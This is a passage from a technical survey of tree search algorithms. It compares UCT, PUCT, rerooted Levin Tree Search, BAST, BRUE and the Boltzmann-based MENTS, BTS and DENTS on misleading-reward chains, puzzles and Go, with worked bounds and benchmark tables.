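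In the 1,000-clue example, giving the root and every clue a weight of 1 limits W to 1,001, so √LTS needs at most about 1,001 · 2⁵¹ visits, the same as the simple method. Orseau and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could do much better on a slightly more general family of trees, since even one that knew all the clues in advance would need about a quarter as many visits on average.

### Misleading and helpful rewards

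For the D-chain, Orseau and colleagues use a uniform policy, give the root a weight of 1 and set the weight of every other node to its reward. The rewards in the side branches add up to (D − 1)/2, so the total weight W is at most (D + 1)/2. Treating the whole path from the root to the best node as one subtask gives

T ≤ (D + 1)/2 · (2^(D+1) − 1), which is less than (D + 1) · 2^D.

For D = 20, this is 22 million visits. Every reward on the way is misleading, but the search from the root still gets at least 1/W, or 9.5%, of the total effort however poor its results are, whereas under UCT that share keeps shrinking.

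If the best node lies at depth D below the side branch halfway down, the reward of ½ there becomes helpful. The search can first find that side branch at depth D/2 and then the best node another D/2 levels below it. The second subtask is harder after weighting, because its starting node has a weight of only ½. The limit is

T ≤ 2(D + 1) · 2^(D/2).

This is 43,008 visits for D = 20, about 50 times fewer than breadth-first search may need. In the earlier tree with a single misleading reward α beside the root, W is 1 + α, which explains the factor of 1 + α over the breadth-first limit.

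These limits are not exact. The last column of the next table counts every node whose cost is low enough for √LTS to visit it before the best node:

| Position of the best node, at depth 20 | Breadth-first search, at most | √LTS, guaranteed limit | √LTS, full count |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the D-chain | 2.1 million | 22 million | 13.8 million |
| Below the reward of 0.5 at depth 10 | 2.1 million | 43,008 | 20,481 |
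| Opposite one misleading reward of 0.5 | 2.1 million | 3.1 million | 2.1 million |

In the last case, the misleading reward does not delay the search. When the root's search reaches depth 20, the search with half the weight has also reached depth 20, so it has visited only nodes that breadth-first search would have visited.

The scale of the rewards also matters much less than in UCT. If a program multiplied all rewards by 100 and left the root's weight at 1, the limit for the D-chain would rise by a factor of about 90, to 2 billion visits. The search could take much longer, but it would still finish.

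### Too many clues

The guarantee depends on the total weight W. If the search keeps finding new nodes with high weights, W can grow as fast as the number of visits, and the limit becomes meaningless.

The search itself can also fail. Suppose every node below the root's left child is a clue with a weight of 1, and the solution is on the right, where there are no clues. With a uniform policy, each child of a clue has a cost of at most 2, because the calculation can start from its parent. A node at depth 2 on the right has a cost of 2 + 4 = 6. If the tree is infinite, the left side always has another node with a lower cost, so √LTS never gets past depth 1 on the right. The D-chain calculation avoids this by counting each reward only once, at the top of its side branch. If every node in a side branch repeated the reward, the D-chain search could get stuck in the same way.

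Orseau and colleagues fix this by lowering the weights as clues accumulate. The first clue gets a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓, and so on, so the total after q clues is at most 1 + ln q. The cost of nodes on the left now rises as the search goes on, and the search soon expands the node with a cost of 6.

For weights that are not all equal, the program divides each new weight by the sum of all the original weights so far, including the new one. √LTS is then never slower than the LTS limit by more than a factor of

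1 + ln(total original weight / original weight of the root).

If every node in a binary tree is a clue and the best node is at depth 20, this guarantees success within about 39 million visits, while breadth-first search needs up to 2.1 million.

The repair raises the limit when the search finds the helpful clue late. In the 1,000-clue tree, the search may find it last and give it a weight of only about 1/1,000, which makes the limit about eight times higher than with equal weights.

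The 2024 paper works through one Sokoban level with four boxes and a solution of 25 moves. A node counts as a clue when the player has just pushed a box onto a goal square, and the weights fall as more clues of the same kind appear. The LTS limit for this solution is 196 million visits. In a simulation, √LTS solved the level in 1,853 visits. The example is a demonstration rather than a benchmark, because Orseau and colleagues designed the level to show the method's strengths.

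They also write that their examples do not show that √LTS is a better choice than MCTS for problems with rewards in general, particularly when those problems involve an opponent or chance. Their guarantees apply to reaching one node in a deterministic tree, which is not enough to prove a forced win. When outcomes are random, a single visit doesn't reveal how good a node is, so averaging becomes useful again.

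√LTS also does not guarantee a short solution. It may follow a chain of clues to a deep solution and miss a much shallower one elsewhere. This is often acceptable in a puzzle, but not if every action uses a lot of time or resources.

### Rerooters built from data

The theory takes the weights as given. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, developed three ways for a program to set them automatically:

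- The clustering rerooter draws a graph of the states it has seen and divides it into clusters that have many connections inside and few between them, such as the rooms of a building. A node's weight is 1 divided by the approximate number of states in its cluster. The first nodes in a new room therefore get high weights, which fall as the search explores the room.
- The heuristic rerooter uses a neural network's estimate h of the remaining distance to the goal. The weight is exp(−10 · h(n)/h(root)). A node that seems half as far from the goal as the root gets a weight of 0.007, and one that seems only a tenth as far gets 0.37. The root itself has a weight of 1.
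- The hybrid rerooter adds the two weights.

Adding the weights of two rerooters can greatly reduce the number of visits a search needs, as well as average out the rerooters' errors. Suppose that in a tree of depth 30, one rerooter identifies a node at depth 10 on the right path and the other identifies a node at depth 20. The search needs up to 4.2 million visits with either rerooter alone, but only about 8,200 with the summed weights, because they split the problem into three subtasks.

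The heuristic weights don't include the logarithmic correction for too many clues. If the network mistakenly rates a large region as close to the goal, the total weight can keep growing while the search explores that region.

Tuero and colleagues tested the rerooters on four deterministic single-player puzzles. In BoulderDash, the player collects diamonds and keys to unlock an exit. In CraftWorld, the player makes tools from raw materials and can get stuck by using them up on the wrong item. The other two were Sokoban and a grid version of the travelling salesman problem, in which returning to a city too early makes the puzzle unsolvable.

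The competitors included plain LTS and weighted A*, which uses a distance estimate but no policy. The strongest was PHS* with subgoals, a method that combines a policy with a distance estimate and generates intermediate target states to guide the search. Each method began with untrained networks and learned from the problems it managed to solve. Training stopped once it could solve 95% of a separate set of problems, or after about 11.5 days of computing time. These are the average numbers of node expansions during training, in millions:

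| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 1,463 (unfinished) | 804 (unfinished) | 173 | 1,654 |
| Weighted A* | 652 | 457 | 131 | 2,060 (mostly unsolved) |
| PHS* with subgoals | 94 | 252 | 127 | 23 |
| √LTS, clustering | 129 | 479 (unfinished) | 171 | 68 |
| √LTS, heuristic | 24 | 165 | 100 | 694 |
| √LTS, hybrid | 28 | 156 | 95 | 13 |

The hybrid needed the fewest expansions in three domains and came close to the heuristic version in BoulderDash. On the travelling salesman problem, the heuristic version needed 50 times as many expansions as the hybrid. Tuero and colleagues suspect that a poorly trained distance estimate sometimes led the search into dead ends and that the clustering weights helped it get out. If so, the estimate acted like a misleading reward, and the search needed the clustering weights to recover quickly.

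After training, they gave each method new problems. The next table shows the average number of expansions per problem:

| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | Travelling salesman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 195,451 | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
| Weighted A* | 481 | 1,888 | 1,201 | 180,381 |
| PHS* with subgoals | 360 | 1,413 | 1,631 | 46 |
| √LTS, clustering | 131 | 8,803 | 2,579 | 84 |
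| √LTS, heuristic | 92 | 2,515 | 2,627 | 55 |
| √LTS, hybrid | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

All methods solved every test problem, except LTS, which solved only 10 of the 100 in BoulderDash. Its numbers in BoulderDash and CraftWorld are huge mostly because its policy had learned almost nothing from the few training problems LTS solved. They do not show how LTS would compare with √LTS if both had the same policy.

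Sokoban is a fairer test because LTS completed its training there. The clustering and heuristic rerooters both needed more expansions than plain LTS, and the hybrid needed only 9% fewer. Weighted A* needed fewer than any of them. Giving the clustering part of the hybrid a weight of 0.6 instead of 1 reduced the hybrid's average to 1,401 expansions, still more than weighted A*. On the travelling salesman problem, PHS* with subgoals needed the fewest expansions.

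The study did not include UCT, PUCT or any other form of MCTS, so the only evidence for preferring √LTS to them is still the proofs and the constructed examples.

Rerooting's advantage over subgoals was clearest when Tuero and colleagues made BoulderDash harder by filling more of the map with dirt, which does not affect the solution but greatly increases the number of states. With 10% dirt, PHS* with subgoals needed 31 million expansions to train, and the heuristic rerooter needed 18 million. With 30%, the subgoal method reached the time limit after solving 11 of 10,000 problems, while the heuristic rerooter completed its training with 28 million expansions. With 50%, the heuristic rerooter needed 72 million, and the clustering rerooter reached the time limit after solving 605 problems.

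Tuero and colleagues attribute the clustering rerooter's weaker results to puzzles without clear bottlenecks. A new cluster is a better sign of progress when few connections lead into it. They found that the boundary of an average cluster was crossed by about 8 connections in BoulderDash with 10% dirt, 17 with 50% dirt, 17 in Sokoban and 35 in the travelling salesman problem. CraftWorld fits this pattern less well. It had only about 10 connections per cluster, but the clustering rerooter failed to complete its training there, so Tuero and colleagues left it out of that comparison.

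## Wider confidence bounds and other ways to back up values

A program can also keep UCT's rule of visiting the child with the highest score but calculate the score differently. Coquelin and Munos proposed three such algorithms in the paper that introduced the D-chain. In all three, the score is very likely to be a true upper bound on the child's value, though for the third this depends on an extra assumption.

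They share a confidence term,

c(n) = √(ln(2M · n(n + 1) / p) / (2n)),

where n is the node's visit count, M the number of nodes in the tree and p the probability that the guarantee fails. The examples for these algorithms use a binary tree of depth 20 and p = 5%.

### Modified UCT

The term c(n) allows for random errors in a node's average, but not for the error that comes from visits to poor leaves. Modified UCT adds an upper limit on that error:

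score = X + (k + 1) · c(n) + k′/n,

with k = ((1 + √2)/√2) · ((1 + √2)^h − 1) and k′ = (3^h − 1)/2. Here h is the number of levels between the node and the leaves. The limit grows exponentially with h because the search at each level adds its own mistakes to those from the levels below.

With probability 1 − p, the regret after n trajectories is at most

((1 + √2)/2) · ((1 + √2)^D − 1) · √(n · ln(2M · n(n + 1)/p)) + (3^D − 1)/2.

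This removes the delay in the D-chain. After half a million visits, a child of the root still has a bonus of about 200,000, so reward differences of 0.05 or 0.1 hardly affect the choice. The search divides its trajectories almost evenly at every node on the path and reaches the best leaf after 2²⁰ (about a million) trajectories, whereas polynomial UCT needs about 10¹⁸⁹.

But helpful rewards hardly affect the choice either. In the earlier example with only zeros on one side of the tree and only ones on the other, modified UCT sends 49.8% of its first trillion trajectories to the zeros, while standard UCT sends about 55 trajectories there. The regret bound is also larger than n until n reaches about 3 × 10¹⁷, so it is uninformative for any realistic budget.

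### Flat-UCB

Flat-UCB treats the leaves as the arms of one large bandit problem. A leaf's score is its average plus a confidence term almost identical to c(n), and the score of any other node is the highest score among its children. Following the highest score down from the root therefore leads to the highest-scoring leaf in the tree.

This avoids the error from visits to poor leaves because the program never uses the average of an inner node. With probability 1 − p, the regret is at most

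6 · (2^D/Δ) · ln(2^(D+2) / (Δ²p)),

where Δ is the gap between the best leaf and the next best. The bound doesn't grow with the number of trajectories. An unvisited leaf has an infinite score, so Flat-UCB tries every leaf once before it repeats any. It therefore finds the best leaf of the 20-chain within 2²⁰ trajectories.

The drawback is that the program learns nothing about a leaf from its neighbours. In the tree with zeros on one side and ones on the other, it has to visit all 524,288 leaves on the zero side, and return to them if the rewards are random. The proof allows up to 13,700 visits to each leaf that is 0.1 worse than the best.

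### BAST

The Bandit Algorithm for Smooth Trees (BAST) assumes that leaves in the same subtree have similar values. More precisely, it assumes that there is a path to a best leaf such that, below the node at depth d on this path, no leaf is worse than the best by more than δ_d. The score of a leaf is X + c(n), and the score of an inner node at depth d is

the smaller of (the highest score among its children) and (X + δ_d + c(n)).

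The second expression lets the program reject a whole branch based on its average. If δ₁ is 0.5 in the tree of zeros and ones, BAST visits the zero side at most about 490 times, however many leaves that side has.

If δ_d is 0 at every depth, BAST becomes UCT with a slightly different bonus. If δ_d is infinite, it becomes Flat-UCB. For a limit that shrinks with depth, δ_d = δγ^d with γ < 1, Coquelin and Munos prove a regret bound of

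6 · (J/Δ) · ln(4M/(Δ²p)) + 54 · ((3δ)^q / η^(2+q)) · ln(4M/(η²p)), with q = ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

J is the number of leaves within η of the best. The bound requires the similarity assumption to hold for every node whose value is within η of the best, not only along one path. J replaces the total number of leaves in Flat-UCB's bound, which helps if few leaves are nearly as good as the best.

One test of BAST was a search for the maximum of a function with a broad bump of height 0.9 and a very narrow peak of height 1. The tree divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 2¹⁷ pieces. Each reward was 1 with probability equal to the function's height, and 0 otherwise. After 10 million trajectories, UCT was still stuck on the bump. BAST had lower regret than both UCT and Flat-UCB when δ matched the function's steepest slope, and a somewhat smaller δ worked even better.

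BAST's user has to choose δ. If it is too small, the scores are no longer upper bounds and the delay can return. In the D-chain, where early rewards mislead, every node on the path before the last has a leaf with a reward of 0 somewhere below it, so δ_d has to be 1 at all those depths. BAST then can't reject any branch early, and its guarantee is no better than that of Flat-UCB.

### What the polynomial bonus repairs

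Shah and colleagues had a different aim. They wanted a bonus for which the 2006 convergence argument actually works.

That argument needs large errors in a node's average to be exponentially unlikely. Shah and colleagues point out that Audibert and others had already shown in 2009 that this fails for the total reward of a UCB algorithm, even in an ordinary bandit problem. In a tree, those totals are the payoffs one level up. Shah and colleagues therefore assume much less: after n visits, the probability that the average is off by z/√n or more in a given direction is at most β/z^ξ, for some constants β and ξ. They then use the bonus

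b · N^(1/4) / √n, with b = β^(1/ξ).

This works because, with z set to b · N^(1/4), the probability that a score is too low is at most N^(−ξ/4), which is small enough for the proof if ξ is large. With a logarithmic bonus, the same assumption only guarantees that this probability shrinks like a power of ln N. Shah and colleagues prove that if the averages of a node's children satisfy the assumption, so does the node's own average, with a larger β and a smaller ξ. They can then repeat the argument from the leaves up to the root.

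The resulting n^(−1/2) rate leaves out the constants, which are enormous. The formulas in the proof imply that, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier b grows to at least 16b²/Δ² from one level to the next. The limit on visits to an inferior child becomes informative only after (2b/Δ)⁴ visits to its parent. For Δ = 0.5 and a multiplier of about 1 at the lowest level, ignoring discounting, this gives:

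| Parent's position | Multiplier b, at least | Parent visits before the limit is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the leaves | 1 | 256 |
| One level higher | 64 | 4.3 billion |
| Two levels higher | 262,144 | 10²⁴ |

With multipliers this large, the search divides its visits almost evenly for a very long time, as modified UCT does. Setting b = 1 at every level avoids this, but the proof no longer covers that version, which needs 10^189 trajectories on the 20-chain.

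Shah and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's bonus qualitatively similar to theirs, but their theorem doesn't cover it. The PUCT bonus shrinks as 1/n, and the theorem applies only to bonuses that shrink no faster than 1/√n.

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, also notes the missing constants and suggests a factor of H|A|/Δ², where H is the depth and |A| the number of actions. This factor greatly understates the initial period because it leaves out the algorithm's own constants, including b. Chang also shows that treating each complete policy as one arm of a bandit, much as Flat-UCB treats each leaf, makes the error shrink faster in the long run, at a rate of (ln n)/n, but with a constant that is exponential in the depth.

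Researchers disagree about whether the logarithmic bonus guarantees convergence. *POLY-HOOT*, which extends the polynomial bonus to continuous actions, states that the logarithmic bonus does not guarantee it. Chang argues that UCT converges because it tries every action infinitely often, and that only the rate is in doubt. The proof by Zhang and colleagues supports Chang for a finite tree with fixed rewards and a unique best action at each node.

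### Backing up the maximum

Averaging makes a good branch look worse than it is. An obvious fix is to give each node the highest value among its children, so the best reward reaches the root as soon as a trajectory finds it.

This doesn't remove the delay before that trajectory. The D-chain inequality requires only that the search has not yet found the reward of 1. Until then, even the best reward found below v_d is 1/D lower than the reward in the side branch next to it, so the same recursion applies to maximums.

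Maximum backup shortens the delay because the lower rewards further down no longer reduce the value of v_d. Repeating the full calculation for polynomial UCT and D = 20 gives a first-hit time of about 10^70 instead of 10^189, though no computer could complete either search.

The same argument covers backups that lie between the average and the maximum. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) uses one such backup, the power mean, with the polynomial bonus, and proves the same n^(−1/2) rate as Shah and colleagues. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, 2025) extends the approach to continuous actions and random outcomes, with a slightly slower rate. A power mean can't exceed the best reward seen so far either, so the lower bound on the D-chain applies to both methods.

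When rewards are random, backing up the maximum can also overestimate a node's value, because the child with the highest estimate may just have had lucky samples. Boltzmann search, which chooses actions at random, also has a version with maximum backups.

### Marking subtrees as finished

The argument does fail for MCTS-Solver in a finite tree. In a game, MCTS-Solver marks a position as won or lost once the search has proved the result, and stops sampling moves with known results. The same idea works for other fixed rewards. The program marks a leaf as finished after one visit, marks a node as finished when all its children are, and never enters a finished subtree again.

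Once the program removes a side branch of the D-chain, the search can no longer choose that branch over the path to the best leaf because of its high average. Whatever bonus it uses, the search therefore stays within 2^D trajectories, the limit for programs that skip finished leaves.

Removing the subtree is essential. Reducing its bonus to zero, as Moerland and colleagues do, leaves its average in the comparison.

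In large trees, this bookkeeping helps only near the leaves, because the search can't finish a very large side branch, let alone an infinite one. Games are easier in one respect, because a single winning reply proves that a move loses, so the program doesn't have to examine the other replies.

### The case for minimising simple regret

Domshlak and Feldman (2013), in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, question whether planning programs should use UCT, since planners need low simple regret and UCT's selection rule, UCB1, is designed for low cumulative regret. They argue that UCT became popular largely because earlier programs had used it, and that most of the successful programs' strength came from additions to it. For example, the Go program MoGo used RAVE, which shares statistics about a move between positions, and with RAVE it worked best with an exploration constant of zero.

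BRUE, an alternative to UCT, separates exploration from evaluation. Each simulation chooses actions uniformly at random up to a switching point, then always takes the action that currently looks best. The program then updates only the value estimate for the action at the switching point, and moves that point for the next simulation so that every depth gets updated.

Random exploration therefore can't lower the estimates of actions higher up, and misleading rewards can't reduce the share of exploration that a branch receives. On the 20-chain, one simulation in 20 consists entirely of random actions and has a 2⁻²⁰ chance of reaching the best leaf, so BRUE needs at most about 21 million simulations on average to reach it.

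BRUE's simple regret falls exponentially with the number of simulations, while UCT's falls only polynomially. The 2013 paper states that BRUE's bound becomes meaningful only after a number of simulations exponential in the depth H, but a 2014 paper by the same researchers gives H² in the exponent.

That later paper, Feldman and Domshlak (2014), *On MABs and Separation of Concerns in Monte-Carlo Planning for MDPs*, introduces MaxBRUE, which combines uniform exploration with maximum backups. After n simulations, the probability that it recommends a wrong move is at most

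3K(3BK)^H · exp(−ε²n / (4K(4BK)^H · H²)),

where K is the number of actions, B the number of possible outcomes of an action and ε the loss from choosing the second-best move. For two actions, no randomness, H = 20 and ε = 0.05, this limit drops below 1 only after about 6 × 10²⁵ simulations. The bound is very pessimistic for the D-chain, where MaxBRUE finds the best leaf after a million simulations on average and recommends the right move immediately afterwards.

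The experiments used Sailing, in which a boat crosses a grid in changing winds. On 10×10 and 20×20 grids, BRUE soon had lower simple regret than UCT, although UCT sometimes found a reasonable move first. A variant, BRUE_IC, which delays the expansion of some nodes, beat UCT from the start. It also had the best overall result in each of five domains from a planning competition, with an average of five seconds of planning time. Simple random sampling without a growing tree did about as well as UCT in these tests, which supports the claim that basic UCT adds little by itself.

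Feldman and Domshlak's later experiments also provide the best counterargument. They compared MaxBRUE with MaxUCT, which combines the UCT bonus with maximum backups, so the two differed mainly in how they explored. MaxBRUE did better in Sailing from the beginning. In the competition domains, the differences were mostly small. MaxBRUE's uniform exploration did well where the numbers of actions and outcomes grew slowly with problem size. In Traffic, where both grow exponentially, the budget was too small for uniform exploration even on the smallest problem, and UCT's focus on promising actions helped.

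With 30 actions per node, uniform exploration follows any particular sequence of four moves on average once in 810,000 simulations. A search limited to a few thousand simulations therefore has to rely on early rewards, even though they are sometimes misleading.

### Rescaling the exploration constant

Choosing the exploration constant automatically is a much smaller change. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* compares 12 ways to set the constant C in the bonus C√(ln N / n). One is a fixed value, and most of the others multiply a chosen factor by some measure of the averages in the tree, such as their range, standard deviation or mean absolute value. Depending on the method, the measure covers the whole tree, one level or one node.

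The tests covered 17 single-player planning problems and 11 two-player games, including chess, Othello and Connect Four. Each search had 100, 500 or 2,500 iterations, and each result is an average over at least 2,000 runs. The best rule was

C = 2σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the average rewards of all actions in the tree. With one setting for all problems, this rule performed 40% better on average than the best fixed constant, which was 16. When the researchers tuned both methods separately for each problem, the advantage was only 4%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not having to tune the constant to each problem's rewards. The rule also had a small lead in the two-player games, where all rewards have the same scale.

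The researchers did not test the rule on misleading rewards, and they left out deterministic single-player problems like the D-chain. The formula suggests the rule would make the delay worse. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most ½, so if all rewards lie in that range, C can't exceed 1, which is less than the usual value of √2.

In the example with two children, every average in the tree lies between 0 and α until the search finds the best reward, so C is at most α. The bonus of B can then reach α only when ln N is at least K, which makes the first-hit time at least e^K, however weak the misleading reward is. For K = 100, this is about 10⁴³ visits, whereas standard UCT needs about 270,000 for α = 0.5 and far fewer for a weaker reward. Rescaling adjusts C to the rewards seen so far, which do not yet include the best reward.

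## Random action choice and rewards for covering new states

UCT and PUCT always visit the child with the highest score, so a branch that looks worse gets no visits until its bonus grows enough to give it the highest score. A search can instead choose actions at random, with higher probability for those that look better.

### A share that does not shrink

The usual way to do this is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). Q is the action's estimated value, and τ is a constant called the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is almost uniform, and at a low one the search nearly always takes the best-looking action. If two actions differ by Δ in estimated value, the worse one gets a share of

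1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ)).

*NeuroSymActive* (2026), a paper on answering questions from knowledge graphs, proves that the best of n actions is chosen with probability at least 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is its lead over the second-best.

These formulas contain no visit counts, so the share stays the same as long as the estimates do. Painter and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that give rewards of 0 and 1. A UCB rule with a constant of 2 chooses the worse action 20 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 9 times in the next 4,000. A Boltzmann policy with a temperature of 1 chooses it about 268 times in every 1,000.

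In the earlier example with two children, A gives a reward of 0.5 and the first 1,000 trajectories through B find nothing. At a temperature of 1, B gets 38% of the visits, so the search finds the reward after about 2,650 visits to the parent, while UCT needs 10⁵⁴. Doubling the number of misses doubles the number of visits needed. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises it to about 150,000, and lowering the temperature to 0.01 raises it to 5 × 10²⁴.

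The algorithms below therefore also choose uniformly at random some of the time. The probability of doing so is

λ = min(1, ε / ln(e + N)),

where N is the node's visit count and ε sets the amount of random choice. With ε = 1, λ is still 7% after a million visits. This reduces the wait at a temperature of 0.01 to about 17,000 visits.

However, a branch with nothing worth finding also keeps its share of visits. At a temperature of 1, the search would send 38% of its visits to B forever. This is acceptable only if the extra visits do no real harm.

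### MENTS, BTS and DENTS

Three tree-search algorithms use this mixture of Boltzmann and uniform choice. They differ in the values they put into the Boltzmann formula.

MENTS (Maximum ENtropy Tree Search), which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses soft values. It computes the value of a node from its children as

V = τ · ln(sum of exp(Q/τ) over all actions).

The soft value is always at least as large as the highest Q, and it grows with the number of reasonable options. If a node has two actions, both worth 0, its soft value is 0.69τ. A full binary subtree of depth d containing only zeros has a soft value of 0.69dτ. In effect, MENTS adds an entropy bonus to the reward, where entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. When the search ends, MENTS recommends the action with the highest soft value.

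Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS) drops the entropy bonus. It backs up the maximum value, or the average over outcomes where chance is involved, and recommends the action with the highest value.

DENTS (Decaying ENtropy Tree Search) keeps the same ordinary values as BTS but records the entropy below each action separately. It chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp((Q + β(N) · H) / τ),

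where H is the total entropy that the search policy is expected to collect below that action. The weight β(N) normally shrinks as the visit count grows. If β is always 0, DENTS becomes BTS. If β always equals τ, it searches much like MENTS. Either way, its recommendation ignores the entropy.

Painter and colleagues introduced BTS and DENTS and tested all three algorithms on the D-chain.

### The 10-chain and the 20-chain

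In this version of the chain, each side branch is a single terminal state. On the 10-chain, UCT never got beyond the reward of 0.9 with any exploration constant tested. MENTS quickly found the final reward of 1 at a temperature of 1.

This is harder for BTS because, until the search reaches the end, each step along the path looks 0.1 worse than the side branch, except the last, where both options have a value of 0. At a temperature of 1, the search takes each of the first nine steps with probability 0.475 and the last with probability 0.5. It therefore takes all ten with a probability of about 0.0006, slightly lower than the 0.001 of a purely random search.

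The soft values in MENTS make the probability of each complete trajectory proportional to exp(reward/τ). The 10-chain has only 11 trajectories, so at a temperature τ of 1, even an ending with an apparent value of 0 comes up about once in 17 attempts. The next table leaves out the uniform choices and gives the average number of trajectories per visit to the end of the chain, once the search has seen all the side branches.

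| Temperature | MENTS, D = 10 | BTS, D = 10 | MENTS, D = 20 | BTS, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,600 | 35 | 1.7 million |
| 0.15 | 830 | 34,000 | 2,000 | 32 million |
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 270,000 | 34,000 | 220 million |
| 0.01 | 10³⁹ | 2 × 10³⁹ | 2 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |

The parameter sweeps of Painter and colleagues fit these figures well. On the 10-chain, MENTS found the final reward at a temperature of 0.15 but struggled at 0.1, and at 0.01 it succeeded only with a high ε. BTS needed either a high temperature or a high ε, and DENTS was slightly faster than BTS. The sweeps also covered TENTS and RENTS, two older variants that use other measures of entropy. TENTS behaved like MENTS. RENTS mostly behaved like UCT and found the reward only with a temperature of 0.01 and ε = 10.

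Setting ε = 10 keeps λ at 1 for the first 22,000 visits to a node, so the search starts out purely random. A random search reaches the end of the 10-chain once in 1,024 trajectories on average, so 22,000 visits are plenty. On the 20-chain it needs about a million trajectories, and there a high ε no longer made the low temperatures work. It even hindered MENTS at the temperatures that did work, because each uniform choice has a 50% chance of ending the trajectory in a side branch.

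BTS never found the final reward of the 20-chain. DENTS made slow progress at high temperatures when its entropy weight was τ / ln(e + N). It solved the chain once Painter and colleagues set the weight separately from the temperature, using τ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a weight of β(N) = 10 / ln(e + N). This weight starts at 10 and is still 0.72 after a million visits.

The success of MENTS and DENTS depends heavily on the side branches being terminal. A terminal branch leaves no further choices, so the entropy bonus favours the path. In the 2007 version of the chain, the side branches are full subtrees that offer as much choice as the path. With the same formula and a temperature of 1, MENTS would then be slower than random search, reaching the end of the 20-chain about once in 2.6 million trajectories instead of once in 35.

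### When the entropy bonus changes the answer

Painter and colleagues also ran the algorithms on a modified 10-chain whose final reward is only 0.5. The best choice is now to take the first side branch and collect 0.9. At a temperature of 1, however, the soft value of continuing along the path is

ln(e^0.5 + e^0 + e^0.1 + … + e^0.8) ≈ 2.74,

while the side branch has a soft value of 0.9. MENTS therefore settles on the wrong action, and more trajectories only make it more certain.

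A lower temperature corrects MENTS's answer on the modified chain but brings back the delay. In the sweep, MENTS was wrong at 0.15 and right at 0.1, and the formula puts the boundary at about 0.139. At that temperature, MENTS needs about 1,300 trajectories to reach the end of the standard 10-chain, slightly more than random search. For the 20-chain, the boundary is about 0.072, and MENTS needs about a million trajectories, as random search does. So no temperature lets MENTS answer correctly on the modified chain and also beat random search on the standard one.

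Painter and colleagues prove that MENTS converges to the right answer if the temperature is at most Δ / (3H ln|A|), where Δ is the smallest difference between unequal action values, H is the depth and |A| is the number of actions. For the 10-chain, this limit is 0.0048. At that temperature, MENTS without the uniform random choices would reach the end about once in 10⁸¹ trajectories.

BTS and DENTS avoid the problem because they recommend actions by their ordinary values. On the modified 10-chain, BTS achieved a reward of 0.9 with every setting. Even when DENTS copied the search policy of MENTS on the modified 20-chain, it always recommended the best action, with a reward of 0.95, because the entropy bonus affected only its search.

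### What an exponential guarantee can hide

For BTS and DENTS, Painter and colleagues prove that expected simple regret after n trajectories is at most C · e^(−kn), for some positive constants C and k. This bound shrinks faster in n than UCT's polynomial rate, but it holds at any fixed temperature, including those at which the search has no realistic chance of reaching the end of the D-chain, so the faster rate does not guarantee better results in practice.

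Both can be true because k can be tiny. If each trajectory reaches the best leaf with probability at least p, the probability that n trajectories all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls exponentially for any positive p. For BTS on the 10-chain at a temperature of 0.01, p is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ without the uniform choices, so the probability hardly changes until n approaches 10³⁹.

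In the proof, k also shrinks with depth. The proof works up from the leaves, and at each level it converts a bound based on an action's visits into one based on the parent's visits. If every action has a probability of at least η, each conversion multiplies k by at most η/2. With two actions, η can't exceed ½, so k falls by a factor of at least 4 per level, or at least a trillion over 20 levels. If η is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of choosing an action whose estimated value is lower by 1 at a temperature of 0.1, k falls by a factor of at least 10⁴⁶ over ten levels.

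*Improved Monte Carlo Planning via Causal Disentanglement for Structurally-Decomposed Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes DENTS as lacking strong guarantees on the probability of choosing a suboptimal action. The proof does bound that probability, but without usable constants.

### Grid worlds and Go

The chain is an extreme case, so Painter and colleagues also used two more ordinary planning problems. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses an 8-by-12 grid with holes in it and receives 0.99^t for reaching the goal after t steps. In Sailing, on a 6-by-6 grid, every move has a cost. They ran each algorithm 25 times per problem.

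In Frozen Lake, UCT and BTS get only zero rewards until a trajectory reaches the goal. MENTS and DENTS did best because falling into a hole leaves no more actions to choose, so the entropy bonus steers the search away from holes. BTS still improved more than UCT over time. In Sailing, where every step gives information, UCT did well, BTS and DENTS did about as well, and the entropy bonus seemed to make MENTS slightly worse.

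MENTS was also much harder to tune. In Frozen Lake, its best temperature was 0.001, while BTS and DENTS used 0.1. In Sailing, all three used 10. On another Frozen Lake map, MENTS wandered before going to the goal at medium temperatures and did not head for it at high ones. This is unsurprising because an extra step lowers the reward by about 0.01 but can add as much as 1.39τ in entropy, where τ is the temperature. The added entropy can therefore outweigh the lost reward once τ exceeds about 0.007.

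Painter and colleagues found that the best temperature for BTS and DENTS tended to have the same order of magnitude as the best achievable value, and they suggest using this as a rule for setting the temperature. If a search has returned only misleading rewards, the best achievable value would have to be guessed.

In the Go experiments, every algorithm used the same KataGo networks and had five seconds per move on a full-size board. Over 100 games per pairing, BTS and DENTS each beat PUCT 58–42 according to the results table, though the text gives 57–43 for BTS. BTS and DENTS split their games 50–50.

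This is weak evidence that random choice itself helps. BTS completed an average of 5,375 trajectories per move, compared with 1,054 for PUCT. A Boltzmann search can run faster because it can draw moves from a precomputed table, which it rebuilds only occasionally, instead of scoring every legal move on each visit. When BTS and the KataGo program each had 1,600 trajectories per move, KataGo won 31–19. Painter and colleagues attribute the advantage in Go to speed. A score of 58 out of 100 is also only 1.6 standard errors from an even result.

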